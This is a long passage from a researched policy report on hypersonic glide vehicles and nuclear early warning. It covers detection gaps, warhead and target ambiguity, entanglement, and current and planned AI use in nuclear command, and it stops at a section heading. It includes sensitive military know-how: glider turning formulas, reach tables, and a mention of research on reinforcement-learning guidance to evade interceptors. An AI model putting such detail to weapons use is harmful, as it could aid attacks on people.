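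An orbital route doesn't save time. Going from China to the United States the long way round means travelling about 29,000 kilometres instead of 11,000, which takes about an hour at orbital speed, twice as long as an ordinary missile. The attacker's advantage is that the defender may not know whether an attack is under way. Infra-red satellites would detect the launch, but it would look like one of the hundreds of satellite launches each year. After that the vehicle would be cold and low. At an altitude of 150 kilometres, it would come over a radar's horizon about 1,400 kilometres away and cover that distance in three minutes. If it released a glider, the glider would fly lower still and could turn away from its original path. A defender might therefore detect the rocket an hour before impact but recognise the attack only a few minutes before.

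### Satellites built to track gliders

American officials have argued since about 2019 that the remedy is to put many more infra-red sensors in low orbit. A sensor 1,000 kilometres up is about 36 times closer to a glider beneath it than the older satellites in high orbit are, so it receives more than 1,000 times as much light from the glider, because brightness falls with the square of distance. But it can observe at most about 7% of the Earth's surface at once, so continuous coverage takes a large fleet. The Mitchell Institute (2022), a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force, urged the Pentagon to place sensors in every kind of orbit, from low to very high, to follow gliders from launch to target and pass the data directly to missile defences.

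Wright and Tracy doubt that the new satellites are worth the expense. They argue that ground and ship radars should detect shorter-range gliders soon enough for interceptors to engage them, and that the money would be better spent on improving interceptors. They cite a US Missile Defense Agency animation in which ships shoot down gliders without the satellites playing a crucial part. Their argument is about shooting gliders down, but leaders could also use the satellite data to judge whether an attack is real.

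The United States has gone ahead anyway, launching two prototypes of the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor and four satellites for a larger network called the Tracking Layer in February 2024. In January 2025 President Trump ordered faster deployment as part of a national missile shield. As of late 2026 the network is unfinished, and launch warning still depends mainly on satellites in higher orbits.

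Once complete, the low-orbit network could restore some of the confirmation lost when gliders approach below the radar's horizon. Sunlight reflected off cloud might cause a false detection on one satellite, but it would be unlikely to do so on another viewing from a different angle, and no reflection could imitate a real glider's path from one sensor's view to the next. But both sets of satellites would rely on infra-red, so a fault in the software that interprets infra-red data, or in the network that carries it, could make them wrong at the same time. Radar might reveal the error, but not until the last few minutes.

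## Can a defender tell what a glide vehicle carries and where it will land?

When a glide vehicle is detected, a leader learns only that something is coming. The decision to fire back or wait also depends on whether it carries a nuclear warhead, where it will land and why the attacker launched it. The answers vary from one country's gliders to another's. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's summary of these weapons, updated in May 2026, and on *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), a yearly survey by the Federation of American Scientists.

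| System | Country | Range | Warhead | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard | Russia | Intercontinental | Nuclear | In service since December 2019, probably in small numbers |
| DF-17 | China | 1,500–2,000 km (some estimates are nearer 1,200) | Conventional, on the Pentagon's recent accounts | In service |
| DF-27 | China | 5,000–8,000 km | Disputed: conventional or able to carry either | Probably in service in limited numbers |
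| Dark Eagle | United States | About 2,800 km | Conventional | First battery close to receiving its missiles |
| Hwasong-16B and others | North Korea | Medium to intermediate | Nuclear-capable, according to Pyongyang | Flight tests since September 2021 |

Russia activated its first two Avangard missiles in December 2019 and has reported adding more since. In November 2023 its defence ministry showed crews loading one into a silo in the Orenburg region. Each SS-19 rocket fitted with an Avangard glider could carry six ordinary nuclear warheads instead, so Russia gives up firepower to get past missile defences.

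Dark Eagle is years late. Two flight tests failed in 2021 and 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026). A launch from Florida succeeded in March 2026, and an Army official said that month that the first battery would soon receive operational missiles. In November the Air Force gave Lockheed Martin a $694 million contract for a separate air-launched hypersonic missile, according to Fulco's *US-China-Russia Hypersonic Weapons Race Accelerates*.

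North Korea's accounts of its tests are not fully reliable. It said a glider it launched in January 2025 flew 1,500 kilometres, but South Korea's military put the distance at about 1,100.

The most widely quoted forecast comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency (2025), in *DIA releases 'Golden Dome' missile threat assessment*. The agency estimates that China has about 600 "boosted hypersonic weapons" and Russia has 200 to 300, and expects them to have 4,000 and 1,000 by 2035. These figures include more than gliders, because the category also covers missiles like Russia's Kinzhal, which mix ballistic flight with some manoeuvring. The agency also expects China to have 60 orbital bombardment missiles by 2035 and Russia fewer than 12, up from none in either country today.

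The agency published these numbers to show what a national missile shield would have to stop, and its older forecasts for China were too high. Kristensen and colleagues note that the agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 nuclear warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. But they also cite reporting that China has added some two million square metres to its missile factories and related sites since early 2020, so rapid growth is plausible even if 4,000 is too many.

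### What is on board

Satellites and radars cannot detect whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead. They measure only heat, position, speed and approximate size, and a warhead's radiation is too faint to pick up from more than a short distance. Warning crews have to infer whether the warhead is nuclear from the type of missile, the launch site, the number in flight and recent events between the two governments.

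Suppose China fired a salvo of DF-17s at an American air base in Japan during a war over Taiwan. American satellites would detect the launches, and for several minutes nobody in Washington could rule out a nuclear attack. Officials who believed the missiles were nuclear might order nuclear retaliation before the first impact, or strike Chinese missiles still on the ground. Kristensen and colleagues describe this danger for the DF-26, a ballistic missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. China has about 300 DF-26 launchers and, they estimate, about 100 nuclear warheads for them. One brigade reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions.

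The evidence that China would put nuclear warheads on its gliders is weaker. In 2022 the Pentagon wrote that the DF-17 might carry them, but it left the remark out of later reports. Kristensen and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated and include no glider in their table of China's nuclear forces. Outsiders have little other evidence. Chinese state television did not show an apparent DF-17 launch until June 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese official media showcases DF-17 hypersonic missile launch for first time* (2026).

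The DF-27 is harder to classify. Kristensen and colleagues say it can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, but they doubt that China needs it for nuclear strikes, because China's longer-range missiles already cover the same distances. The Pentagon's 2025 report lists it among conventional missiles, for use against ships and land targets. At full range it could reach Alaska or Hawaii. American warning crews have always been able to assume that any missile fired at the United States from that far away was nuclear. If the DF-27 is conventional, they can no longer be sure, and they could mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one or a nuclear missile for a conventional one.

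In the 2000s Congress refused to pay for conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles, partly because Russia could not have told them from nuclear ones. Supporters of American gliders then argued that a glider's low, turning path would show that it was not a nuclear missile. That argument became much weaker when Russia put a nuclear warhead on its Avangard glider.

Dark Eagle should be the least ambiguous system in the table, since the United States is not known to be developing nuclear gliders, but it could still be mistaken for a nuclear weapon. STRATCOM, which runs American nuclear forces, will also control Dark Eagle's use, at the direction of civilian leaders. The Navy plans to fire a version of the same missile from ships and submarines. A Chinese or Russian officer who saw STRATCOM preparing a strike, or a missile rising from the open sea, would have to rely on American statements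 about the warhead. No such mistake is known to have happened, and the risk is inferred from how the United States has organised the programme.

Sceptics reply that ballistic missiles have posed this problem for decades. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea all use medium- or intermediate-range missiles for both nuclear and conventional roles. Since 2022 Russia has fired many Iskander and Kinzhal missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, at Ukraine, and no NATO government mistook a launch for the start of a nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so these launches do not show how a nuclear-armed defender would react.

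During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile approached an air base near Islamabad. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. Sanaullah had a political reason to exaggerate, but his account fits the missile's speed and the short distance it had to travel.

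Leaders can also wait for the first impact. A handful of missiles cannot destroy the second-strike force of the United States or Russia, so either government would lose little of its ability to retaliate by waiting to learn whether the warheads are nuclear. Waiting is harder for a country with a small arsenal, or when the missiles seem to be heading for the capital. It also gets harder as salvos grow, which is one reason the forecasts for 2035 matter.

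Russia took steps to prevent a misreading in November 2024, when it fired a new missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. President Putin stressed its hypersonic speed, but Oreshnik is a ballistic missile, not a glider. It can carry nuclear warheads but did not on this occasion. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia had sent the United States an automatic notice 30 minutes before launch through a nuclear risk reduction channel between the two countries, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving brief notice. Russia gave up little by sending the notice because the target was a third country. A government attacking American forces would be much less willing to give them half an hour's warning. Even with a notice, the recipient must rely on the sender's claim about what the warhead is.

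In *Is It a Nuke?*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Acton (2020) argues that misidentifying a missile on the ground probably carries a greater risk of escalation than misidentifying one in flight. If a government saw an enemy's mobile launchers leave their garages and wrongly took them for nuclear ones, it would think an attack more likely, which is how the spiral of precautions begins. It might also destroy nuclear launchers that it mistook for conventional ones. Such mistakes could last for days and involve dozens of launchers.

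Gliders could also make it harder to identify missiles before launch. Kristensen and colleagues note that the DF-27 strongly resembles a DF-26 with a glider on top, so an analyst working from satellite photographs would have to tell a probably conventional weapon from one that may be nuclear. Acton thinks nuclear-armed states should ideally reconsider ambiguous missiles, but he expects those states to keep them. Some may value the ambiguity because it makes an enemy more cautious.

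### Where it is heading

Soon after radar operators start tracking a ballistic warhead, they can predict where it will land, because its arc is already fixed. A glider's landing point depends on turns it has not yet made. The area it could still reach shrinks as it slows.

A glider turns by rolling to one side. For a roll of angle σ, Tracy and Wright's equations of motion imply that, while slowing from speed v₀ to speed v, it can change its heading by approximately

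(L/D) × sin σ × ln(v₀ ÷ v)

in radians. With their lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6 and a roll of 45 degrees, a glider that slows from 6 to 3 kilometres per second turns by about 73 degrees. Applying this along with the drag formula gives the distances below. The last row contains Tracy and Wright's own results.

| Speed | Time since the glide began, if flying straight | Furthest reach ahead | Furthest reach to either side |
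|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/s | 0 minutes | 7,100 km | 2,800 km |
| 5 km/s | 9 minutes | 4,200 km | 1,800 km |
| 4 km/s | 15 minutes | 2,500 km | 1,100 km |
| 3 km/s | 21 minutes | 1,300 km | 600 km |
| 1.6 km/s | 28 minutes | 400 km | 200 km |

The region under threat is about the size of North America at the start of the glide and, in Tracy and Wright's comparison, about the size of Pennsylvania by the last row. They present that as a tight limit, which is right for a glider flying to its maximum range. But a glider going from western Russia to the eastern United States would glide for only about 15 minutes and arrive at around 4 kilometres per second with some 2,500 kilometres of range unused, so the region would still be very large shortly before impact.

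Uncertainty about where a glide vehicle will land matters for a launch decision because different targets call for different responses. Washington and the nearest Minuteman silos are more than 2,000 kilometres apart, but early in the glide both could be within reach. The president would be under pressure to launch the missiles before losing them if the gliders seemed to be aimed at the silos, or to give an order while someone still could if the target seemed to be Washington. A country that is not the target might also think that it is. For example, an American glider fired at North Korea could still be able to turn towards China for several minutes of its flight.

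A glider cannot use all of this freedom, because turning is slow and shortens its range. David Wright told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a glider at 15 times the speed of sound would need seven minutes to turn 30 degrees, on a curve with a radius of about 4,000 kilometres, and would lose about 15% of its range. By dropping further into denser air, it could turn in half the time but would lose 25% of its range.

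Defences around the target further reduce a glider's sideways reach. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a technical study of weapons that approach through orbit, finds that to evade interceptors near the target, a glider must begin its final dive before it slows below about 3 kilometres per second. By the formulas above, this cuts the sideways reach at the start of the glide from 2,800 kilometres to about 1,600. The limit would not apply to a glider aimed at an undefended target.

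Continuous tracking also narrows the possible targets. If American satellites perform as Tracy and Wright expect, warning crews could rule out targets as they watch the glider turn, and radars would take over within the last few hundred kilometres. Ballistic missiles have some of the same ambiguity. A missile with several warheads can aim them at widely separated places, and the defender cannot be sure where until the missile has released them. Gliders extend this uncertainty from the first few minutes after the rocket burns out to the last part of the flight.

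Researchers are applying AI to both attack and defense. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) describes a system that combines three types of neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) to predict the path of a simulated hypersonic missile. Such predictions are most reliable when the real missile flies like the simulated ones, but an attacker can deliberately choose an unusual route.

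*China Seeks More "Penetrating" Hypersonic Missiles*, Osborn's article for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, describes a 2022 paper from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics that proposed using deep reinforcement learning to guide a glider past interceptors. In this method, a neural network learns by trial and error, whereas today's gliders mostly follow manoeuvres that engineers program before the flight. Osborn found no clear evidence that China has put reinforcement learning into the DF-17 or DF-27, and warned that neural networks could bring new reliability problems.

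If China did adopt it, the glider would still have the target its launch crew gave it, but nobody on either side would know its route in advance. A swerve away from an interceptor could look to a third country like a turn towards its territory. The attacker also could not tell that country beforehand what route the missile would take.

### Why the attacker fired it

Even a defender who knew the warhead was conventional and had seen where it landed could misunderstand the purpose of the strike. Many of the systems a country uses to watch for nuclear attack and command its nuclear forces also help it fight conventional wars. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for example, also detect shorter-range conventional missiles and alert the defences that shoot them down, so an enemy would have good military reasons to attack them even in a purely conventional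 war.

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes two ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. In the first, misinterpreted warning, China or Russia might blind an American radar to get its conventional missiles through, and Washington might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. In the second, the damage-limitation window, a government that thinks nuclear war may be coming, and is losing the sensors and communications it would need to limit the damage, might act while it still has them. These losses create pressure to act even if the government reads the attacker's intentions correctly.

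The major nuclear powers have signalled that they might answer such attacks with nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems and nuclear command among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider nuclear use. Russia's published doctrine has a similar provision for attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response. Kristensen and colleagues report that, despite China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, Chinese officials have said privately in the past that the country reserves the right to use them if someone attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

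Long-range gliders put more of these systems within reach of conventional weapons. According to a Carnegie Endowment volume on entanglement, Russia had very limited ability to make non-nuclear strikes on American strategic sites, but hypersonic weapons could increase it. Possible targets included the warning radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska. Other weapons threaten satellites. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) states that China almost certainly plans to attack satellites in a war with the United States, using jammers and lasers as well as missiles.

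Aircraft may be the next targets for glide vehicles. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had developed gliders that release air-to-air missiles against aircraft thousands of kilometres away, and named the E-4B as a possible target (Straits Times, *China develops missile to target planes thousands of kilometres away*, 2026). The E-4B is a converted Boeing 747 from which American leaders could direct nuclear forces if an attack destroyed the command posts on the ground. The United States has only four. China might want to shoot one down because it also helps run a conventional war, but Washington could easily interpret the loss as the start of an attack on its nuclear command.

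The report rests on one unnamed person, and the weapon would be difficult to use. According to a summary in Hindustan Times' *China develops hypersonic missiles to target planes miles away*, a flight could take 20 minutes or more, and the defender could mistake the launch for a nuclear attack. An airliner-sized jet covers about 300 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the glider would need fresh information about its target throughout the flight. Other aircraft, such as tankers and radar planes, are more likely targets because an air campaign depends on them every day. But the defender would not know which aircraft a glider was targeting until very late.

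Recent attacks on Russia's nuclear forces suggest that governments do not escalate easily over such losses. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukrainian drones damaged the Armavir radar in 2024, or after they destroyed several of its long-range bombers at their bases in June 2025. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that Ukraine itself would follow with a nuclear strike. An American president who lost a radar to a Chinese or Russian glider would fear a nuclear strike from the attacker.

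Such a president would also find it harder to wait for impact, which is safe as long as the surviving sensors would reveal a larger second wave in time to respond. Acton argues that even limited strikes on American warning systems could undermine the country's ability to monitor a nuclear attack. A few accurate conventional gliders might be enough to do that.

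## What does AI do in nuclear command and control today?

The warning sensors and command posts that gliders could threaten have always relied on computers, but specialists seem to disagree about whether they also rely on AI. John Shanahan is a retired American general who ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI programme. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades.

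Much of this disagreement is over what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner count programs that follow fixed rules, which warning crews have used since the 1950s. Shanahan is concerned with newer software that learns from data, such as image recognition and the language models behind chatbots.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

In rule-based automation, engineers write down the conditions under which a program acts. A program for a warning satellite might report a missile if a hot spot exceeds a set brightness, lasts for several scans and moves as a rocket would. The same data always give the same result, and an engineer can check which conditions triggered the report. The rules fail in situations the engineers did not foresee.

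American nuclear warning began with software of this sort. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it to SAGE, a 1950s air-defence network whose large computers processed radar data and guided interceptor aircraft. Later missile-warning radars used automatic signal processing to pick out possible missiles from cluttered echoes. By the 1970s, the DSP satellites were automatically separating rocket plumes from the background. The false alarm of 1979 did not involve machine learning.

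A machine-learning classifier sorts things into categories using patterns found in examples. Engineers give it thousands of past detections, each labelled as a real missile or a false alarm. In a simple design, the software multiplies each measurement, such as speed or altitude, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers then choose the score above which the software reports a missile. Setting it higher reduces false alarms but causes the software to miss more real missiles.

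Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have preferred deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, because people can predict and verify what they will do. But a trained classifier can be deterministic and still be hard to predict and verify. A large neural network has millions of weights or more, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular detection scored 0.9. Engineers have to test the network on many cases, and they have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to test it on.

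A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and uses this to write replies. It can summarise a hundred intelligence reports or draft a list of military options. Its errors are harder to measure than a classifier's, which engineers can simply count, because its answers are open-ended. It may answer the same question differently when asked again, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones.

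### What the United States uses and what it is building

According to Shanahan, American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing them. There is more public evidence of AI use in some of these functions than in others.

| Function | In use | Being built or explored | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for attack | Rule-based detection and tracking; software that fuses data from many sensors | A classifier to remove false missile tracks; fusion of sensor data with intelligence reports | Comparing a suspected launch with recorded ones; spotting faulty sensors |
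| Planning | Ordinary planning software | Faster war-gaming and mission modelling | Revising strike plans after a first exchange |
| Advising leaders | No public evidence of AI | Decision support | Modelling an enemy's likely reactions during a crisis |
| Giving orders | No public evidence of AI | AI to defend command networks against hackers | Rerouting messages around jamming or damage |
| Managing forces | Maintenance forecasts and operator training, on Mishra and Reiner's account | Not known | Checking quickly which weapons have survived an attack |

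### Watching for attack

The clearest case of machine learning in nuclear warning is a project to remove false missile tracks, detections that look like missiles but are not. Sodders (2023) reported in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, a Space Force press release, that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, or about nine an hour, with some 1,200 false events for every real one. These figures imply only five or six real events a month. That looks low, since rockets launched satellites more often than that in 2023, so the two figures may count different things.

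The software compares dozens of features of each track, including its motion, speed and altitude, and labels it real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. At that rate, operators would have fewer than two tracks an hour to examine instead of nine. The project grew out of an in-house competition and had a budget of $5.4 million, which is small for missile warning. Its manager wanted to leave operators only the final decision.

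John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which developed the software, told C4ISRNET in 2024 that more sensitive sensors make the problem worse because they pick up more false tracks. The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025, but neither the Space Force nor Northrop appears to have announced that crews are using it. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still described what the software could do "if successful".

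The Space Force has replaced some of the ground software it uses to process missile-warning data. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone* reports that a warning squadron accepted the second instalment of the new system, FORGE, which will also include tools developed elsewhere. A false-track classifier could be one of them, though that is a guess.

Shanahan's statement that no state intends to put AI directly into nuclear command is therefore too strong if it covers warning, because the classifier would work on the satellite data that warning crews use to judge whether an attack is under way. His statement is more accurate for the later steps, in which people advise the president and send orders.

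NORAD, which issues one of the two ratings of confidence in an attack, uses software called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner report that these data used to be kept in separate systems and that operators can now assess threats faster. It is not public whether Pathfinder has any part in the nuclear rating.

A more ambitious project is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, invited companies to build an AI system that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* requires the system to display data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. The software must attach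 a confidence score to each alert, give its reasoning and record where the data came from. It must also help attribute events to particular countries or weapons, and distinguish between objects flying close together, which existing tools do badly.

A delay of five seconds would matter little to a president, who would have several minutes to decide. Software could shorten the minutes that warning crews spend judging the first satellite data, if they trusted it, but it could not shorten the time it takes to find the president. Speed matters more for shooting missiles down. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes the project as one of several efforts to bring AI into missile defence. Northrop, for example, announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July.

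The alerts are meant to work whether an analyst approves each step, a person supervises and steps in when necessary, or other machines act on them automatically. The project description does not mention nuclear weapons, and automatic action against a satellite-jamming attempt or a single incoming missile falls far short of automatic nuclear retaliation. But a system that combines missile warnings with intelligence reports would help the people who judge whether a nuclear attack has begun, and little would stop them from using it. Proposals were due on 24 September 2026, so any working version is some time away.

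This work is partly a response to gliders. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, argues that missile defences must integrate AI to cope with the speed and manoeuvres of new weapons. It is developing interceptors, based in low orbit, that could attack missiles as they glide, and wants to demonstrate them by 2028.

Other uses are still only proposals. Agahi describes software that would compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of past launches, and software that would detect when a sensor was giving strange readings because it was broken. The second would address a weakness, since technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

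### Planning and advice

Planners need to be able to change the prepared strike options during a crisis. Hays suggests that AI could help revise plans after a first exchange by estimating which forces and communications had survived. The president would still choose, but the software would influence which options were listed, and Weiner's survey experiment suggests that the list affects the choice.

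There is no public sign that AI has any role in the conference where the STRATCOM commander briefs the president. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the "critical decision nodes" of nuclear command. He sees a possible use for software that works like a very fast war game, modelling how an adversary might react to each American move and pointing out options that advisers had missed. He rates software that decides which information reaches a command centre's screens first as a medium risk, because it could bias a decision without recommending anything.

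### Orders and upkeep

A launch order is only a short coded message, so there is little for AI to do. Congress has also declared that AI should not weaken the requirement for deliberate human action in carrying out a launch order. AI is more likely to be used in the networks that carry the message. Scharre and Depp (2026) cite the cyber security of these networks as their example of recent progress on nuclear AI.

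Hays discusses a further step, software that would detect jamming or damage and reroute messages faster than a person could. This would make it harder for an enemy to cut the president off from the forces. But if the new route left out some of the people who should be on the line, authority would in practice pass to whoever was still connected, without anyone having decided that it should.

Evidence on AI's use in managing nuclear forces is poor. Mishra and Reiner list maintenance forecasting and operator training among current uses, but they do not name a nuclear system that relies on either. Both are plausible and probably the safest uses, since a wrong forecast about an antenna leads to an unnecessary repair or a breakdown, not to a launch. The main obstacle may be the age of the equipment, because machine learning needs digital records and many parts of the wider command network are only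 now moving from analogue to digital. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, by Shanahan's count.

### What Strategic Command wants

STRATCOM has become much more open about wanting AI. Mishra and Reiner point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention the technology. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, said that advanced AI would give the command an advantage in making decisions and help it combine conventional and nuclear forces (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*, 2025). In March 2025 he told senators that STRATCOM "will use" AI to enable and speed up human decisions, and that people would keep control of every step critical to a president's decision.

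In the same statement, Cotton spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that STRATCOM had not yet adopted it there. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, made similar points at an intelligence conference in Tampa in August 2026. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he wanted AI to flag changes before human analysts could notice them, and to provide decision support and war-gaming tools for leaders. He said that AI would not replace people in key decisions, and acknowledged that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into service.

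Mishra and Reiner conclude from the change in language that integration is gaining momentum. Scharre and Depp, however, wrote in June 2026 that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which they say is concentrating on AI for intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. Their view fits the record better, because the only classifier publicly linked to nuclear warning has not been confirmed to have entered service, and commanders' speeches are a poor guide to what their staff have installed. All of these writers depend on what the government chooses to publish, so a classified programme could prove any of them wrong.

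### Russia, China, Britain and France

Less is known about the other nuclear powers. Shanahan also found no intention among them to integrate AI directly, but a lack of evidence means much less in closed governments than in Washington, where companies compete publicly for contracts and commanders answer senators' written questions. Hays expects China and Russia to build increasingly sophisticated AI into their nuclear command systems, but he does not identify a system that either country has fielded.

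Russia has long used automation in nuclear command and control, but its Perimeter system for relaying a launch order is decades older than modern machine learning. Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo meant to cross an ocean, steering itself for days. Outsiders do not know whether it steers using machine learning, and steering a weapon after launch is different from deciding to launch it.

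China has a stronger reason to want classifiers, because its apparent move towards launch under attack would require software that sorts real launches from false ones. Many of its warning satellites and radars are new, so its engineers would not have to fit modern software to machines from the 1970s, whereas American engineers often must. No public document shows what software China's warning centres run, so this is an inference from its needs. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not rule out using AI for warning and planning.

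Britain and France have less need for AI to speed up a launch. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and France's are on submarines and aircraft, so neither country has silo missiles that it must launch before an attack destroys them. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy promises human political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. This wording allows for such use but doesn't disclose any. Britain also shares in American missile warning, so an error by an American classifier could also reach London.

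### The indirect route through conventional systems

AI outside nuclear systems can still affect nuclear decisions. Shanahan thinks its spread into neighbouring systems is "all but certain", and he worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are told. Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses computer vision to find objects such as vehicles in drone video and other imagery. It is meant for conventional operations, but the same imagery can show an enemy's missile launchers.

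In a crisis with China, for example, a vision model might wrongly label a column of lorries as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst short of time might ask a language model to summarise the day's reports, and the summary might mention an "unusual dispersal of missile forces" but omit the doubts in the original. A second agency might repeat the finding in its own briefing. The president's advisers would then have two reports that seemed to confirm each other. If an ambiguous missile warning arrived, they would be more likely to believe it.

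Such repetition can make an attack seem more likely than the evidence justifies. Suppose the advisers start with odds of 1 to 20 that China is preparing an attack, or about 5%, and that a report of dispersing launchers is three times as likely if China is preparing an attack as if it is not. One report raises the odds to 3 to 20, or 13%. Two independent reports would raise them to 9 to 20, or 31%. If both reports came from the same mistaken label, the advisers would estimate a 31% chance of an attack. Counting the label once would have given 13%, and because the label was wrong, the estimate should have stayed at about 5%.

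Human analysts could already make this error, and Shanahan accepts that some effects of AI may not differ much from what came before. But AI makes the error harder to notice. Many offices may use the same vision model and so receive the same mistakes, and a language model can remove the wording that would have shown that two reports had the same origin. However, a good model can examine far more images than people can, so it might catch a real dispersal that analysts would have overlooked, or show that a feared one had not happened.

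Official plans would bring conventional and nuclear information closer together. STRATCOM is responsible for the integrity of the American system that warns of and assesses attacks, while Space Command runs the sensors and the computers that fuse their data. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*, Correll told senators before he took over STRATCOM that adding "non-traditional" sensors to this system was critical and cost-effective, because data from more sources would make warnings more accurate. He did not say which sensors he meant or whether AI would process their data. More independent sources would help expose false alarms, but each may come with its own software, which may have been tested only for conventional use.

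Language models may be the most direct way for AI to enter nuclear planning. Nearly two million people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, according to GovCIO Media. Most of them do not work on nuclear weapons, but some write or read assessments that nuclear planners use. Shanahan considers today's language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, and wants officials to disclose any use of them in work on nuclear options. The models have improved a great deal since he made that judgement in September 2025, but their reasoning is still hard to check.

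In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI in conventional operations to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster. Agahi cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. AI helped to pick targets in the campaign, but that does not prove it caused this mistake, since armies also strike the wrong buildings without it.

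Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon's top priorities for AI are intelligence analysis and planning. These are the uses through which AI could indirectly influence a nuclear decision, so the low priority of nuclear AI is only partly reassuring. In a long crisis, officials could trace a worrying report back to the image or intercept behind it, but a president with only seven minutes would not have time and would have to rely on whatever the advisers already believed.

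## Would AI in early warning prevent false alarms or make them more convincing?

Missile-warning crews have dealt with false alarms for as long as they have had long-range radars. In October 1960, the moon rising over Norway caused a radar in Greenland to report dozens of incoming Soviet missiles (Gulf News, *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*). Supporters of AI in early warning hope it would catch such mistakes sooner. Critics expect it to make its own mistakes, which people would be slower to doubt.

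Most doubtful signals never reach senior officers. Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the American ones for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conference calls about odd sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four times they escalated to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They never held a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

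Two of the four threat conferences followed computer faults, and the other two concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar picked up a falling rocket body, which led to a false report of a submarine missile launch off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, who took the call for the White House, found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise. The area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

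### What failed, and what exposed the error

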